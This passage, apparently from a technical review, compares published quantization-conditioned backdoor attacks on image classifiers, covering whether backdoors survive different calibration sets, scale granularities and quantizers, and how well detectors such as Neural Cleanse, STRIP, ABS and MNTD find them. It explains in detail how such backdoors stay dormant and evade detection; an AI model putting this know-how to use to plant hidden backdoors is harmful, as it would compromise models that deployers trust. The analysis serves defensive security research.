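| Hong and colleagues | 99.16% | 100.0% | 99.25% | 98.68% |
| Ma and colleagues | 99.11% | 96.74% | 96.84% | 96.37% |

All three attacks worked in every setting, and the two-stage attack had the lowest average each time. The differences are too small to matter to someone deploying the model, but they don't support the idea that joint training produces weak backdoors. The standard deviations were usually below 2 points. The rerun also tested the two-stage attack at 4 bits and on Tiny ImageNet, which the original results don't include.

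Three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. Li and colleagues were studying a defence, so they needed models with working backdoors, and they don't report how many training attempts failed. Their results therefore can't show which attack fails least often. They tested Hong and colleagues' attack on VGG16 at 4 bits, where it had worked in the original paper, but not at 8 bits, where it had failed.

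The two-stage attack also produced models with low clean accuracy when Li and colleagues reran it. They tried more than five times to match the published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the published settings, but their full-precision model reached only 86.43%. They give the target as 93.44%, but that is the accuracy of the clean ResNet18 in the original paper, where the compromised one scored 93.93%. On Tiny ImageNet, the compromised model reached 35.5%, compared with about 58% for a clean network.

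Li and colleagues suspected that the first stage ended before the network finished learning. When they extended that stage, accuracy rose to about 93% on CIFAR-10 and 58.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The next table compares the three versions of the attack on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10.

| | Original paper | Rerun, published settings | Rerun, longer first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, full precision | 93.93% | 86.43% | 93.02% |
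| Attack success, full precision | 0.63% | 2.67% | 3.20% or 9.20% |
| Clean accuracy, int8 | 93.47% | 85.16% | 92.49% |
| Attack success, int8 | 99.71% | 99.11% | 97.43% |

With the longer first stage, the attack produced an accurate model with a working backdoor, so the original finding remains valid. An attacker who used the published settings might get a model 7 points less accurate than a clean one, but could notice the gap before releasing the model and train it for longer.

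The backdoor in the more accurate model was also less well hidden than the original results suggest. Li and colleagues give its full-precision success rate as 3.20% in one table and 9.20% in another, and one of these is presumably a typo. Their clean network put 0.44% of triggered images in the target class, or about 40 out of 9,000, while the compromised model put either about 290 or about 830 there. A tester who already had the trigger might notice either number.

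In the defence experiments by Li and colleagues, the main CIFAR-10 results use two-stage models with about 86% accuracy, and only a supplementary test uses the more accurate model. All of their two-stage models came from the PyTorch version of the code, so they did not re-test the nine TensorFlow Lite results from the original experiments.

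## Does the backdoor survive a quantization method the attacker did not expect?

The backdoor usually survives if the deployer's method rounds the weights to the integers the attacker prepared for. It can fail if the method uses a different step size for the weights or cuts off large activations. The evidence is better for activations than for weights. The main test of step size used an attack that destroys accuracy, not a backdoor, and some results for specialised quantizers contradict each other.

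### Calibration images

Tian and colleagues designed their attack to work whichever images the deployer used for calibration. To test this, they quantized the same compromised models with three calibration sets of 1,000 images each. One set came from the training data. Another contained similar images, with CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 models and Chinese traffic signs for the GTSRB models. The last contained photographs of house numbers, which resemble neither training set.

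The table shows the average attack success rate over five models in each setting, for the distilled variant and for the plain joint loss.

| Dataset | Network | Distilled, training images | Distilled, house numbers | Plain, training images | Plain, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 68.7% | 99.1% | 63.5% |
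| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 99.8% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 68.4% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 88.1% | 56.5% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 73.9% | 67.8% | 96.6% | 88.7% |

Calibrating with images of house numbers instead of training images reduced the attack's success rate in every setting, but by very different amounts. The distilled ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 dropped about 11 points, from an average of 80.0% to 68.7%, while the distilled VGG-16 on GTSRB dropped 32. With the plain loss, all three CIFAR-10 networks dropped between 30 and 38 points, so on that dataset the plain-loss attack was more reliable under normal calibration but more sensitive to unfamiliar images.

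Similar images caused much smaller drops. On CIFAR-10, no average fell by more than about 2 points. MobileNet on GTSRB dropped the most, by 14 points with distillation and 15 with the plain loss. Oddly, both MobileNet attacks did worse with Chinese traffic signs than with house numbers, but results varied so much between models that this difference may mean little.

Most of the low averages combine good and bad results. The distilled VGG-16 on GTSRB had a standard deviation of 37.3 points when calibrated with house numbers, so some of the five backdoors must have worked far better than others. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the calibration set, so a deployer could not use it to tell whether the backdoor had survived.

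Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on the two-stage attack and found almost no effect. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and calibrated it in TensorFlow Lite with 100 images from one of three datasets.

| Calibration images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.69% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.39% | 99.70% |
| GTSRB | 90.89% | 100% |

Here the unrelated images lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and left the backdoor intact. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method over joint training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that.

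Calibration affects only the range of each layer's activations, and the converter clips any value outside it. Suppose that calibrating on training images gives a layer a range of 0 to 6, and calibrating on house numbers gives it a range of 0 to 4. If the trigger produces an activation of 5.5, the model calibrated on house numbers reduces it to 4. If ordinary images rarely produce values above 4, this weakens the trigger's effect but barely changes accuracy, which is the pattern Tian and colleagues saw. They didn't examine the activations, so this explanation is untested.

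Several differences could have protected the two-stage attack from the same problem. Its larger trigger may produce a stronger signal. Its backdoor began as an ordinary one, so the triggered images may have been further from the boundary between classes. The two groups also didn't use the same unrelated images, and TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch may choose different ranges even when given the same images.

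The number of models tested also matters. Ma and colleagues report one result per calibration set, all from one architecture. If Tian and colleagues had tested only ResNet-18 on GTSRB, they would have seen 98.9% or more with house numbers and could also have concluded that calibration makes no difference. A fair comparison would run both attacks with the same trigger, toolkit and images.

The disagreement matters little to a deployer who follows the usual advice and calibrates with images like those the model will process, because both attacks generally still work in that case.

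### Activation formats and back ends

A deployer using TensorFlow Lite can also change how the software stores activations. Ma and colleagues prepared models for full-integer quantization, then converted them in two other ways. One kept the weights in int8 but stored activations as 16-bit integers, which have 65,536 possible values instead of 256. The other was dynamic-range quantization. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

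| Network | Int8 activations, fixed range | Int16 activations, fixed range | Int8 activations, dynamic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.35% | 99.38% | 99.40% |
| ResNet18 | 99.71% | 99.71% | 99.71% |
| ResNet50 | 99.78% | 99.80% | 99.81% |

Success rates changed by at most 0.05 points and clean accuracy by at most 0.07. Such small changes are expected because all three options round the weights identically. The experiment confirms that the backdoor doesn't need a particular activation format, but it doesn't test unfamiliar weight rounding.

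The group didn't test float16 conversion. Converting a weight of 0.0537 to float16 changes it by at most about 0.000015, while int8 quantization at a scale of 0.01 can change it by up to 0.005. Because the maximum error is more than 300 times smaller, the float16 model should behave almost exactly like the full-precision one, and the backdoor would probably stay dormant.

PyTorch's two back ends may be a slightly harder test, because they quantize weights differently. The two-stage backdoor worked equally well on both. But Ma and colleagues don't describe how the back ends differ or confirm that they tested the same released model on both, so it is hard to know how large a change the backdoor survived.

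### Changing the size of the rounding step

A change in the weights' step size is a more serious test of the backdoor because it changes the rounding errors themselves. The step size depends on whether the deployer uses one scale per layer or one per channel, and on the bit width they choose.

Hong and colleagues prepared models for each kind of scale, then quantized each model with both kinds. They ran this comparison on the attack that destroys accuracy, and neither the main paper nor its appendix gives a matching table for the backdoor. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits. A figure near 10% means that the attack succeeded, and a figure near the clean model's accuracy means that it failed.

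| Network | Clean model | Prepared per layer, converted per layer | Prepared per layer, converted per channel | Prepared per channel, converted per layer | Prepared per channel, converted per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.2% | 22.3% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.6% | 19.4% | 82.5% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| ResNet18 | 93.6% | 10.0% | 93.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

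An attack prepared for quantization with one scale per channel also worked when the deployer used one scale per layer. An attack prepared for one scale per layer failed on three of the four networks when the deployer used one scale per channel. It worked on the fourth, MobileNetV2, although Hong and colleagues conclude that the attack can't transfer in that direction.

The pattern is less consistent at other bit widths. At 4 bits, the models prepared per layer collapsed under per-channel conversion too, with accuracies between 10.0% and 29.7%. The ResNet18 prepared per channel collapsed under per-layer conversion at 8 and 6 bits, but kept 78.7% accuracy at 7 bits and 51.6% at 4 bits.

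Smaller rounding errors may explain the 8-bit results. In the earlier example, the filter with small weights has a step of 0.01 with a shared scale and 0.001 with its own, so having its own scale makes its rounding errors ten times smaller. An attack that relied on the larger errors would lose most of its effect. At 4 bits, the errors are much larger even when a filter has its own scale, and they may be large enough for the attack to work.

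This doesn't fully explain why the attack works in the other direction. The larger errors also differ from the ones the attacker planned for, so they may not produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. This is less of a problem for an attack meant to destroy accuracy than for a backdoor, because almost any large disturbance will make a network inaccurate, whereas a backdoor has to send triggered images to one class and classify other images normally. The table is therefore stronger evidence that a backdoor built for per-layer scales would fail under per-channel scales than that one built for per-channel scales would work under per-layer scales.

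The two-stage attack would probably survive a switch from per-channel scales to a shared scale better than the reverse. An attacker who prepares for a shared scale of 0.01 can move each weight by up to 0.005 when hiding the backdoor, which is five steps in the filter with a step of 0.001. Per-channel conversion would preserve most of that movement, so the quantized model would resemble the released one, with its backdoor still hidden. An attacker who prepares for per-channel scales can move a weight in that filter by only 0.0005, a twentieth of the shared step. If the weights are spread evenly, at most about one in twenty would round to a different integer under a shared scale, and the backdoor might well return. Ma and colleagues didn't test either case directly.

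An attacker can avoid most of this uncertainty by preparing for per-channel scales, the default in both main toolkits. The mismatch that makes the attack fail is the less likely one in practice.

The attack may also work at bit widths it was not trained on. Hong and colleagues trained the accuracy-destroying attack on four bit widths but tested it on five, from 8 bits down to 4, so at least one was new. The accuracy of the ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 models on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.0% at every width tested. The paper gives 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits as an example of the widths used in training, which suggests that the new one was 4, the easiest width to attack.

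### Quantizers designed to reduce error

Some quantizers try to preserve accuracy better than ordinary rounding does, and a method that brings the quantized model closer to the original might also keep the backdoor dormant. Hong and colleagues tested three such methods, all published in 2019:

- OCS (outlier channel splitting) duplicates channels that contain unusually large weights and halves the values, so that the layer needs a narrower range.
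- ACIQ limits unusually large activations before rounding them.
- OMSE chooses the scales that give the smallest squared error in the weights and activations.

In the main results, which use ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, OCS and ACIQ had almost no effect on the backdoor at 8 bits. Its success rate was 99.7% with OCS and 99.4% with ACIQ. At 4 bits, the success rate fell to about 70–75%.

OMSE greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The 8-bit rate fell to about 25%, where 10% would mean the trigger had no effect. With the trigger, the model still assigned at least 1,500 of the 9,000 images from other classes (17%) to the target class.

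When the researchers turned off OMSE's activation clipping, the success rate rose to 88%. They infer that the backdoor doesn't rely on unusually large weights but may produce unusually large activations, which clipping reduces. This fits the possible explanation for the calibration results, in which a narrow activation range would reduce them by accident. But the backdoor survived ACIQ, which also limits activations, in the same set of results, so the effect must depend on where each method sets the limit or on another difference between them.

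The appendix repeats the tests on more networks, and two of its three figures for ResNet18 at 8 bits contradict the main results.

| Quantizer | Backdoor success, main results | Backdoor success, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| OCS | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| ACIQ | 99.4% | 12.0% |
| OMSE | 25.0% | 97.7% |

Taken at face value, the appendix reverses the finding, with ACIQ stopping the backdoor and OMSE failing to stop it. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, but there are clues to a possible cause.

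The ACIQ results seem to come from two different models. The backdoor's success rate at full precision is 12.8% in the main results and 11.3% in the appendix. The 11.3% matches the model that Hong and colleagues prepared with one scale per layer, while their version of ACIQ uses a scale for each channel. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that they retrained models with the granularity each quantizer uses. If they did this for the main results but reused the older models in the appendix, the two figures could both be right. The other networks in the appendix behave as this would predict at 8 bits:

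| Network | Full precision | Ordinary 8-bit | OCS, 8-bit | ACIQ, 8-bit | ACIQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.6% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 10.2% | 33.7% |
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 29.8% | 32.5% | 96.4% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 12.0% | 96.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | Not tested | 5.5% | 0.0% |

With ACIQ at 8 bits, every backdoor's success rate is within 4 points of its full-precision value, so quantization hardly activated the backdoors. At 4 bits, the backdoors in VGG16 and ResNet18 worked again. The accuracy-destroying attack showed a similar pattern when the scales didn't match. If mismatched scales also explain the ACIQ results, these results are the closest the paper comes to testing how granularity affects the backdoor, and they suggest that an attacker who prepares for the wrong kind of scale will fail at 8 bits.

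The appendix's OMSE figures may be a mistake. They put the backdoor's success rate on VGG16 at 85.6%, although ordinary 8-bit quantization produced only 30.8%. That 85.6% is close to the model's clean accuracy at 8 bits, which was 85.7%. The figures for AlexNet and MobileNetV2 are also within a percentage point of those models' clean accuracies, so the researchers may have entered accuracy instead of attack success. This wouldn't explain ResNet18's figure of 97.7%, because its clean accuracy was 91.4%. The 25% in the main results is better supported because the text discusses it and reports a follow-up test, but it comes from one network and one dataset.

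OCS is the only one of the three with consistent results. It left the 8-bit backdoor almost unchanged in ResNet18 and reduced it by 5 points in AlexNet. OCS narrows a layer's range, which changes the step size, so the backdoor from the joint attack apparently survives some change in step size. Training for several bit widths at once may have helped, since each width has its own step size.

Hong and colleagues also tested BRECQ, a more elaborate method from 2021 that uses the Hessian to estimate how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights and then tries to limit the damage from rounding. It gave no protection in their experiment. A ResNet model prepared for the accuracy-destroying attack had 9% accuracy after 4-bit conversion, whereas the method normally keeps about 93% on CIFAR-10. This result contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that this kind of quantization "provides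 some resilience against our attacks", but agrees with the discussion at the end of the paper.

The measured result deserves more weight than the sentence in the introduction, but it provides little evidence about backdoors. The researchers report one accuracy figure, at 4 bits, and no backdoor result for this method at any bit width.

### An attacker who controls the quantizer

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes earlier quantization-conditioned attacks as highly sensitive to changes in rounding direction or in the distribution of activations, and argues that even a minor change to the quantization procedure can disable them. As evidence, it cites the defence by Li and colleagues, which deliberately changes how weights round.

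That defence shows that a carefully chosen change can stop the backdoor, but not that any small change will. The two-stage attack survived new calibration images and two new activation formats with almost no loss, and the joint attack survived OCS. The claim about rounding is better supported than the claim about activations, because the per-layer attacks failed under per-channel scales.

The 2021 attacks work when the deployer quantizes the model with an unmodified tool. The paper therefore overstates what earlier attackers need when it says they must control both training and quantization.

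The 2025 attack, QURA, assumes that the attacker controls the quantization software, so they don't need to predict how the model will be quantized. An honest developer trains a clean network and gives it to a conversion service or an open-source tool, along with a small calibration set. The attacker could be the service provider, an employee with access to its systems, or someone who has slipped malicious code into a package that the tool depends on. The attacker's code adds a trigger to copies of the calibration images, then rounds weights up or down so that the quantized model keeps its accuracy but responds to the trigger.

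An early experiment in the paper shows that rounding choices alone can create a gap in accuracy between clean images and images with a white square. The rounding of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was chosen to keep each layer's output steady for clean images while changing it as much as possible for images with the square. The gap was large at 4 bits and much smaller at 8 bits. The full attack, which is more selective about which weights it uses, reached a 100% success rate on VGG-16 with a 0.8% loss of accuracy.

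The QURA paper describes its attack as robust to different quantization methods, but the malicious code performs the quantization itself, so it never meets a method the attacker did not expect. Its success therefore doesn't show that a backdoor planted in training would survive an unfamiliar converter. The two attacks also call for different precautions. A deployer who switches to an obscure quantizer might disable a backdoor that the supplier prepared for TensorFlow Lite, but would then have to trust the new tool's code.

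## Can backdoor detectors find it before or after quantization?

Detectors usually miss the backdoor in the full-precision model because the trigger doesn't work there. Some can find it after quantization, but not reliably. In the largest test on int8 models, the detector Neural Cleanse flagged four of nine. A 2025 benchmark reported that int8 conversion defeats every detector tested, but that result probably comes from its test procedure.

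### How the four detectors work

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to that class. This pattern is normally large. If adding a small white square makes the network classify any image as "aeroplane", the pattern for that class will be much smaller than the others. The detector calculates an anomaly index from how far each pattern's size is from the median, and counts an index above 2 as a backdoor.

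STRIP checks incoming images rather than the model. It makes about 20 copies of an image, alters each one heavily, for example by blending it with another picture, and runs the network on all of them. If the image contains a working trigger, the network keeps predicting the target class, whereas its predictions for an ordinary image vary across classes.

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) changes the value of one neuron at a time and measures how the network's output changes. When a single neuron seems able to make the network predict a particular class, ABS tries to construct a trigger that activates that neuron. It flags the model if the trigger produces that class on more than 88% of images.

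To use MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), a tester trains thousands of "shadow" networks, some clean and some with known backdoors, and then trains a meta-classifier to tell the clean ones from the backdoored ones by their output scores. The meta-classifier gives any new network a suspicion score.

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS all need a working trigger to detect a backdoor. While the backdoor is dormant, the white square doesn't make the model predict the target class, so a search for a small trigger pattern finds nothing unusual. When STRIP blends triggered images with other images, the model's predictions vary as they would for clean images. MNTD could still detect the backdoor, because the attacker's training might leave traces in the model's output scores even when the trigger has no effect.

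### MNTD on full-precision models

Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow networks, half of them clean, for each combination of network and dataset, and averaged the results of five meta-classifiers. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. The table covers only full-precision models.

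| Dataset | Network | Ordinary backdoor | Joint attack, plain loss | Joint attack, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack made backdoored ResNet-18 and MobileNet models harder to detect, but not undetectable. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of clean models, MNTD catches 86% of ordinary ResNet-18 backdoors, 48% of those from the plain version of the attack and 44% of those from the distilled version. The VGG-16 results mean little because the researchers could not get the MNTD meta-classifier for that architecture to work properly even on ordinary backdoors.

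Each AUC for the joint attack comes from only 5 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. Moving one backdoored model from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.2, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.77 is meaningless, and even the drop from 0.96 to 0.74 is barely more than one model could cause. The drop is credible mainly because it recurs across settings. The plain attack scored lower than the ordinary backdoor in five of the six settings, and the distilled attack did so in all six.

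### Why some scores fell below chance

On GTSRB, MNTD usually gave models with the plain attack lower suspicion scores than clean models. Its AUC was 0.05, so reversing the scores would separate the two groups nearly perfectly.

Tian and colleagues suspected that the meta-classifiers were reacting to the simulated quantization in the attacker's training, not to the backdoor. To check, they trained models with the same simulated quantization but no trigger and compared them with clean models trained normally.

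| Network | GTSRB, plain attack | GTSRB, no backdoor | CIFAR-10, plain attack | CIFAR-10, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| MobileNet | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The GTSRB scores are low with or without a backdoor, which supports the explanation. A tester can't fix the detector by reversing its answers, because an honest supplier's model would probably also score low if it was trained with quantization-aware training. Adding networks trained with simulated quantization to the shadow set might help, but Tian and colleagues didn't try this.

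In the CIFAR-10 columns, MNTD sometimes seems to detect something besides the simulated quantization. MobileNet scored 0.82 with the backdoor and 0.38 without it, so the attack probably left some trace in the full-precision model even though the trigger had almost no effect there.

### What distillation changes

The distilled variant imitates the clean network's output scores, which reflect its confidence in the top class and the likelihood it assigns to other classes. The released model therefore resembles a clean one in its scores as well as its predicted classes. This should help the attacker evade MNTD, which works from output scores.

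For quantization, distillation made little difference on CIFAR-10, where MNTD's average detection rate at the same false-alarm limit was 56% for the plain attack and 48% for the distilled one. On GTSRB, distillation raised the detection rate from 9% to 39% because it moved the unusually low suspicion scores back towards those of clean models. Distillation helped the attack more with pruning on CIFAR-10, where the rate fell from 66% to 38%.

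The distilled variant had a clearer advantage when tested with Neural Cleanse. The next table averages the detection rates over all six combinations of network and dataset, again allowing false alarms on at most one clean model in ten.

| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Plain loss | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 72% | 33% | 43% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87% | 30% | 17% |

Flagging one model in ten at random would catch 10% of the backdoored ones, so Neural Cleanse was only slightly better than chance against the distilled attack. It also tended to flag the wrong class. At this threshold, it flagged the real target class in only one of the 30 plain models and one of the 30 distilled ones.

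Training for this stealth is less reliable, since the distilled runs failed more often at 8 bits. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile for an attacker depends on which detector the repository uses.

### The two-stage attack at full precision

Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their nine released models. Eight had an anomaly index below 2. The ninth, ResNet50 on MNIST, had an index of 56.9, so a cautious tester would have rejected it, even though Neural Cleanse flagged the digits 4 and 8 as targets when the actual target was 0.

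Neural Cleanse was also unreliable on ordinary backdoors. It missed two of the six first-stage models on MNIST and GTSRB, whose backdoors were fully active at full precision. It can also raise false alarms. Tian and colleagues found that it flagged six of ten clean MobileNets on GTSRB at the usual threshold of 2, so they reported AUC instead.

STRIP showed most clearly that the backdoor goes dormant. On the first-stage ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, predictions were far more consistent for triggered images than for clean ones. On the released model, the two groups overlapped so much that STRIP could not separate them. Ma and colleagues report the same tendency in the other networks and datasets. A tester inspecting a model would not normally have triggered images to give STRIP anyway.

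ABS and MNTD also failed to detect the backdoor in the released models, but they missed ordinary backdoors in the same experiments, so their failure is not evidence that the backdoor was well hidden.

### Neural Cleanse and STRIP on int8 models

After the two-stage models were quantized, Neural Cleanse detected four of the nine backdoors, according to both the results table and the text of Ma and colleagues' paper. However, the table and the text give different sets of four. The table below shows the anomaly indices and whether the text names each int8 model as detected.

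| Dataset | Network | Released model | Int8 model | Named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 1.66 | 2.72 | Yes |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.92 | No |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 56.9 | 0.91 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 1.07 | 3.21 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 1.16 | 3.11 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.91 | Yes |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 1.13 | 1.01 | Yes |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 1.73 | 3.25 | No |
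| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 1.42 | 1.09 | Yes |

Only VGG16 on MNIST appears in both lists. The numbers are more believable than the text, because the text's list includes two ResNet50 models, while the paper says elsewhere that Neural Cleanse fails on ResNet50 even after quantization. According to the numbers, it worked on two of the three VGG16 models, two of the three ResNet18 models and none of the ResNet50 models.

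When Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor, the pattern it reconstructed looked much like the real white square, which is better evidence than an index above 2. Some patterns from the cases it missed also resembled the square, so a tester who looked at the patterns as well as the index might catch a few more backdoors.

The smaller PyTorch Mobile experiment showed the same pattern. The released VGG16 had an index of 1.24, and its int8 versions had indices of 2.57 with FBGEMM and 3.32 with QNNPACK, so Neural Cleanse flagged both.

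STRIP again separated triggered images from clean ones after quantization, on both toolkits. It works only when someone presents the trigger, so it is useful for monitoring a running device but not for inspecting a model before release. It also runs the network 20 more times for each image, which is a heavy load for the small devices that need int8.

### ABS and MNTD on int8 models

Ma and colleagues tested ABS on 20 clean and 20 compromised VGG16 models for each dataset. The int8 models, like the clean ones, scored below the 88% threshold. ABS also missed the ordinary first-stage backdoors at full precision. The researchers offer one explanation that covers both failures: ABS assumes that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor, which they had found to be true only when the attacker poisons a very large share of the training images, such as half. They also suggest that int8 activations hit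 the limits of their range, which makes harmless neurons look like compromised ones. This may contribute to the int8 result, but the problem doesn't arise at full precision.

Ma and colleagues tested MNTD on 20 clean and 20 compromised VGG16 models trained on CIFAR-10. The AUC was 0.50 before quantization and 0.47 after. The meta-classifiers tended to score every model above the threshold, so the detector did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the coarse output scores of int8 models.

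Tian and colleagues obtained the opposite result. On the distilled CIFAR-10 models quantized with PyTorch, MNTD's AUC rose from 0.49 at full precision to 0.89 after quantization for VGG-16, from 0.77 to 0.99 for ResNet-18, and from 0.87 to 1.00 for MobileNet. Coarse output scores therefore don't always prevent detection. Ma and colleagues also used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the one combination for which Tian and colleagues couldn't train a good meta-classifier either.

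That leaves the 0.89 for VGG-16 hard to explain, because MNTD had reached only 0.60 on ordinary backdoors in the same network. It is unclear from the test description whether the clean models were quantized too. If they weren't, the detector may have been partly detecting quantization rather than the backdoor.

Tian and colleagues write that testing the compressed model will reliably reveal the backdoor. For quantization, this claim is based on those three MNTD scores, all from one dataset and one variant of the attack. They ran Neural Cleanse on pruned models but not on quantized ones, because rounding leaves the method without a usable gradient. They suggest the straight-through estimator might fix this problem but didn't test it.

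An attacker can also avoid detection after quantization by choosing a less common kind of backdoor. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a trigger that worked only on images from one source class evaded all four detectors at both precisions.

### A benchmark in which int8 defeated every defence

*Quantization Blindspots*, a December 2025 preprint, tested five defences on ordinary backdoors and found that none detected them after int8 conversion, although the attack success rate stayed above 99%. If int8 conversion really prevented detection, inspecting the quantized model for dormant backdoors would be pointless too.

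The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, each with a 3-by-3 white square as the trigger. Besides Neural Cleanse and STRIP, they tested Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which look for poisoned images that produce unusual activations inside the network. The fifth defence was Fine-Pruning, which is normally used to remove backdoors. They adapted it to flag networks with many inactive neurons.

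| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Defences that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| CIFAR-10, int8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| CIFAR-10, simulated 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| GTSRB, full precision | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| GTSRB, int8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| GTSRB, simulated 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

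Four of the five defences had already failed at full precision, so their failure at int8 shows nothing about quantization. The researchers suggest that the standard settings didn't suit their models. A simpler reason is that the published procedure gives each defence only clean images, whereas STRIP, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work by picking out triggered or poisoned ones.

The evidence against int8 therefore consists only of Neural Cleanse's results on two models. The benchmark also includes no clean models, so it can't measure the defences' false-alarm rates.

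The "int8" models were probably not very quantized either. The researchers used PyTorch's dynamic quantization function, and according to PyTorch's *Quantization* page, dynamic quantization doesn't cover convolutional layers. They used version 2.0, and the documentation for PyTorch 1.11 and PyTorch 2.1 lists the same gap. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, that leaves only the final layer, with about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. This would explain why accuracy and attack success didn't change by even a tenth of a point. (TensorFlow Lite's option of the same name does round the convolutional weights, which is why it activated the two-stage backdoor.)

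Rounding 0.05% of the weights seems unlikely to hide a backdoor that still works 99.8% of the time. The pattern sizes that Neural Cleanse found on CIFAR-10 suggest another cause. At full precision, the target class needed a pattern of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After int8 conversion, every class had a pattern of size exactly 27.9.

The researchers attribute this to flat regions that quantization creates in the loss. But a real search would be very unlikely to find ten different patterns of identical size. Neural Cleanse optimizes each pattern to succeed while penalizing its size. If the software passed back no gradient from the network, only the size penalty would act on the patterns, and it would shrink them all by the same amount.

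PyTorch's documentation supports this reading, since it describes quantized operations as able to make predictions but not calculate gradients. The reading isn't certain, though, because Android's *quantized backward*, a PyTorch source file, contains a function for passing gradients through dynamically quantized layers of this kind, at least when each layer has a single scale.

The 4-bit results also suggest that the problem lies in the adaptation, not in Neural Cleanse itself. In those tests, the researchers rounded the weights but kept the calculations in floating point, so gradients were available, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor on GTSRB despite much coarser rounding. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 4-bit rounding had ruined the classifier's accuracy. Ma and colleagues' detections on int8 models are further evidence that Neural Cleanse can work after quantization when it is applied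 to a suitable version of the network.

The preprint advises running detectors before quantization. That is sensible for the ordinary backdoors it tested, but a backdoor that is dormant until quantization passes that inspection. The preprint also advises testing the configuration that will be deployed, so following both recommendations means scanning the model before and after quantization.

### What a pass shows at each precision

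Passing a detector is stronger evidence that a model is clean when the detector catches more backdoors. Suppose that 10% of the models submitted to a repository are backdoored (an invented figure), and that the repository runs Neural Cleanse on them at full precision, with the detection rates that Tian and colleagues measured.

| Kind of backdoor | Detection rate | Compromised share of the models that pass |
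|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 1.6% |
| Joint attack, plain loss | 30% | 8.0% |
| Joint attack, distilled | 17% | 9.3% |

Passing a detector's scan at full precision is good evidence that a model has no ordinary backdoor with a small, fixed trigger, but almost no evidence that it lacks a quantization-conditioned one, because the share of compromised models is nearly as high among those that pass as among all the models scanned.

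A pass on the int8 model is somewhat stronger evidence that the model is clean. Neural Cleanse missed five of the nine two-stage backdoors at that precision. At that miss rate, about 6% of the models that pass would be backdoored, whether the false-alarm rate on clean models is 0 or 10%. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and a pass would be weaker evidence if the trigger worked only on images from one source class.

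A tester can learn more when the int8 model fails the test than when it passes, especially if they have also scanned the full-precision version. In the four int8 models that Neural Cleanse caught on TensorFlow Lite, the index rose from below 2 to above 2 after conversion. Quantizing a clean model shouldn't cause that rise, although neither group measured how much it changes the index. If the reconstructed pattern is also a small square in one corner, the tester has a candidate trigger and can stamp it on ordinary images to see whether the int8 model misclassifies them.

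## What removes the backdoor, and why do the papers disagree about random noise?

Two defences from 2024 removed all three of the main attacks in their developers' own tests, with no loss of accuracy on the two main datasets. Simpler remedies worked against only some attacks. Adding random noise to the weights before quantization stopped the two-stage attack in one paper but barely affected a joint-training attack in another. Fine-tuning removed most of the joint-training backdoors but left the two-stage one intact.

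### The two noise experiments

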